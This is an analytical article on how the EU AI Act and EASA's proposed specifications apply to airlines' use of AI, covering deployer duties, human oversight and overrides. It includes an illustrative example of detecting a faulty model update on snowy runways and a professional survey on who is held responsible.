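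The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised Article 2(2) of the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Under the revised article, only three parts of the Act apply in full to Section B: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws.

Article 108, one of those amendments, changes Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation safety law. Under the change, the European Commission must take Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act into account when it makes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components. That section covers risk management, training data, documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

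This duty falls on the Commission, not on airlines or manufacturers. It is weaker than a duty to apply the requirements, because the Commission can adapt them to aviation. Even so, the European Union expects aviation law to include corresponding requirements "in due course".

Until July 2026, Article 108 required the Commission to consider the AI Act only when writing rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft. The Omnibus extended this requirement to seven more articles of Regulation 2018/1139, including Articles 31 and 32 on air operations. Its recitals describe this as a technical correction, but it matters a good deal to airlines because the rules on air operations govern how they run their flights.

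The Omnibus also tightened the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software intended only to assist users or improve efficiency does not meet the first condition. A system that recommends diversion airports might still meet the second, even if its provider describes it as user assistance, because an aircraft could run off a runway if the system gave the wrong stopping distance.

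### Do the deployer duties bind an airline?

Article 26 is in Section 3 of the same chapter, which deals with the obligations of providers and deployers. It requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

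These duties do not directly bind an airline in its use of safety-related AI on board, because Article 2(2) leaves out Article 26 and Article 108 carries over only Section 2. For machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B, the Commission must ensure that the rules also reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. But those are providers' duties, so the machinery rules need not include Article 26 either.

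Aviation law therefore has to take account of the design requirements for human oversight, but not the requirements for the people who carry it out. Article 14, in Section 2, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the people doing this to be competent and trained. A manufacturer could satisfy an aviation version of Article 14 with an excellent override, and an airline could then assign crews who had never practised using it.

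Existing operating rules fill much of this gap. Regulation 965/2012, on air operations, requires an airline to train its crews, manage safety hazards, and ensure that the products and services it buys meet the applicable requirements. These duties apply to learned systems as they do to any other equipment, but they do not specify how an airline should compare two versions of a model or what the provider must tell it.

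Article 26 can impose duties directly on an airline for AI it uses on the ground. Software that assigns flights according to pilots' behaviour or personal traits could fall under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses in employment. Under the Omnibus, the deployer duties for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. An airline could then have more explicit AI duties for its rostering software than for the systems that help pilots land.

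### EASA's first proposal

EASA published its first proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to Section 2 of the AI Act. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In statements to Halldale, EASA described the main requirements:

- *Human oversight.* The design should help operators understand the system's limitations and intervene safely. The most critical uses need stronger oversight.
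- *Explanations.* The system must be explainable to the people who use it in operation.
- *Training.* Industry and the authorities must develop the necessary expertise.
- *Monitoring.* Organisations must set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.
- *Updates.* A model may not learn while in service. New versions must go through a controlled and documented process.

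The training requirement is the vaguest of those described here. An airline can check whether it has set a performance indicator, but "necessary expertise" could mean anything from an online course to a simulator trial with hidden failures.

The specifications are mainly for organisations seeking approval for an AI system, usually as its provider. An airline that developed its own system could be in that position. EASA (2025) reported that the Lufthansa Group was investigating a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. An airline that builds such a tool takes on much of the provider's work and cannot blame a supplier for missing information.

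NPA 2025-07 does not bind anyone yet. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. That proposal matters more to airlines because it should show which duties belong to them and which stay with the manufacturer.

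### Is the human role realistic?

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It said the role has to be clear and workable, with training, alerts, an override and a way to recover. EASA suggested that authorities ask, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

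This is the right question, and asking it properly about MCAS would have exposed the weakness in Boeing's assumptions about pilots. But the paper sets no standard for a good answer. The authority learns almost nothing if a company replies that trained pilots will monitor the system, so it should ask for trial results from ordinary crews.

The same paper proposes a test for AI tools that airlines and other approved organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need separate qualification. If the organisation relies on the output without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The test is sensible as long as the person verifying the output checks it more thoroughly than the pilots who accepted Hanover in the diversion experiment did.

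The end user's role becomes harder to define at Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present".

EASA's September paper suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for decisions made by advanced automation. The answer may therefore depend on the operation. A remote supervisor can still have a limited duty, like the drone coordinator's. If no end user is present, none can be responsible for stepping in. The airline would have to answer for where and when it used the system, and the provider for how the system behaved within its stated limits.

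Airlines may have time to work this out. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. But a Level 1 system can get worse after an update, and airlines need to be ready for that much sooner.

### An update that fails on snowy runways

Suppose a northern European airline uses a machine-learning system that finds the runway by camera and shows pilots the path to it. The provider releases an update trained mostly on images from warmer places, and the new version misjudges the edges of snow-covered runways. All figures in this example are invented.

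The system makes an error when its path differs from the correct one by more than a set limit. Before the update, it made errors on 0.5 per cent of approaches. Afterwards the error rate is 5 per cent on snowy runways and unchanged elsewhere. The airline is the provider's only customer flying to snowy runways that month.

| Data examined | Approaches in a month | Errors expected with the old version | Errors expected with the new version |
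|---|---|---|---|
| All the provider's customers | 20,000 | 100 | 102.7 |
| This airline | 600 | 3 | 5.7 |
| This airline, snowy runways only | 60 | 0.3 | 3 |

The provider is unlikely to notice 2.7 extra errors among 100. The airline's total is not conclusive either, because the old version would produce six or more errors in about 8 per cent of months. However, the old version would produce three or more errors on snowy runways in only 0.35 per cent of months. The airline can therefore detect a fault the provider would probably miss, but only if the airline groups its data by runway condition.

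The airline may still need more than a month to detect the fault. If it investigates only after three errors on snowy runways, it has a 42 per cent chance of missing the fault in the first month. Investigating after two errors reduces that to 19 per cent, but causes false alarms in nearly 4 per cent of months. EASA's proposed ban on learning in service would help, because the model would change only on known dates and the airline could compare the model's results before and after each change.

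To count errors, the airline needs a record of the path the system displayed and an independent measurement to compare it with, such as the aircraft's satellite position. The airline cannot make this comparison if the system stores its output in a format that only the provider can read.

The airline then has to find out whether the update caused the errors. The provider may refuse to share its training images for commercial reasons, but it could share its test results for each runway condition without revealing the images. It will probably want the airline's flight recordings in return. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from European and international pilots' associations, holds that flight monitoring data may not leave the monitoring programme without specific consent. The airline should therefore agree terms with its pilots before it needs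 to send any recordings.

In principle, the airline can suspend use simply by telling its crews not to use the guidance on snowy runways, and they could still use it on the other 540 approaches. But the aircraft must be allowed to fly without it, which depends on the airline's minimum equipment list, an approved list of items that may be out of service. The airline can go back to the old version only if that version is still approved. If the airline relies on the guidance to land in poor visibility, suspension will also cause diversions and cancelled flights, so its managers will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

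Retraining could take longest. Suppose 180 pilots fly these routes and depend on the guidance. If they train in crews of two and each crew needs a two-hour session, they need 180 hours in a simulator. If the simulator has six spare hours a day, that takes 30 days. An airline that keeps its pilots in practice at flying without the guidance could suspend it the same day.

| Step | Evidence the airline needs | Contract term |
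|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | The displayed path and an independent record of the aircraft's position, grouped by runway condition | Readable recordings and notice of every update |
| Obtain the provider's data | Test results for both versions on snowy runways | Disclosure of these results within a fixed time, such as 72 hours |
| Suspend use | Error counts that reach a limit set in advance, and permission to fly without the system | The right to refuse or reverse an update without penalty, and continued support for the old version |
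| Retrain crews | Simulator results showing that crews can land safely without the guidance | Training material and simulator software before each update |
| Resume use | Results for the corrected version on the airline's own routes | A deadline for the correction and a trial period |

The airline can complete all the steps, but most of them depend on terms it must negotiate before buying the system. A small airline may have as little bargaining power as a small drone company.

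EASA could reduce this dependence in its second proposal by requiring providers to give every operator the recordings, test results and notice of changes. Airlines should have a matching duty to analyse their own data and act on the findings. Air France's conviction, now under appeal, rested partly on its failure to make enough use of its own crews' incident reports, so an airline would be unwise to leave all the monitoring to the manufacturer.

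### Whom aviation professionals would hold responsible

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the results of an EASA survey that closed in January 2024 with 231 valid responses. Nearly 78 per cent of respondents were senior professionals, and about 17 per cent worked for regulators. In one scenario, set in 2035, an AI system kept aircraft apart while a human planner coordinated traffic entering and leaving the sector. The AI failed, and two aircraft came too close to each other, without further consequences.

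Respondents chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable:

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air navigation service provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the AI | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Manufacturer of the AI | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Berlenga concludes that professionals assign responsibility first to the organisation that deploys the AI. But the survey listed the designer and the manufacturer separately, although they are often the same company. Together they received 37.6 per cent of the answers on responsibility, slightly more than the deployer. The deployer is clearly ahead only on accountability, with 39.0 per cent compared with 28.2 per cent for the designer and manufacturer combined.

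The low figures for the human planner are also less striking than they look, because the scenario stated that the AI had caused the incident and the planner's job was to coordinate traffic, not to separate it. Respondents might judge a pilot who failed to use an override more harshly. EASA recruited respondents through its AI community and online channels, and three-quarters worked directly with AI, so they may not represent pilots and controllers in general.

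Respondents agreed much more strongly on regulation, with 227 of 231 wanting rules on accountability for highly automated or AI-based systems. One wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine."

### Would a guaranteed override be enough?

ECA and IFALPA argue that people who remain accountable for AI-assisted decisions must keep "a commensurate degree of control, understanding and authority", which is close to the principle that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. They also warn that when responsibility is unclear, people may protect themselves from liability instead of choosing the best outcome. The captain with smoke in the galley could be tempted to follow the AI's advice because that might be easier to defend than rejecting it.

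The associations want AI to offer pilots options, never a single fixed outcome, and to show how it selected the options and its confidence level. Pilots should start every action themselves and be able to override any automation that uses AI. It should also be possible to reconstruct exactly what the system showed a person at any time.

These demands suit a decision to divert, but the rule against fixed outcomes is too broad. A pilot seconds from a collision needs a single instruction, as TCAS gives, and having to choose between several manoeuvres would make her less safe.

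A guaranteed override gives the pilot authority, but not information or practical ability. Being able to override the automation was not enough for the busy captain in the taxi example or the crew of Ethiopian 302.

An override satisfies the test only if ordinary crews can recognise in time that they need it, use it, and then control the aircraft without the system. They must also avoid using it when the system is right, and they must keep these skills over time. Of the eight scenarios in Berlenga's survey, respondents were least comfortable with one in which AI took over controllers' work, because they expected to lose the ability to recover manually if the AI failed.

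Even an override that worked perfectly would not have shown pilots that the update was faulty. The airline's 180 pilots fly 60 snowy approaches a month in crews of two, so each pilot flies one about every six weeks and would see an error about once in 30 winter months. The pilot can reject the guidance on that approach but cannot tell whether the error is a rare mistake or the result of a bad update. The airline has the data from every approach, so it must be responsible for recognising the pattern and withdrawing the update.
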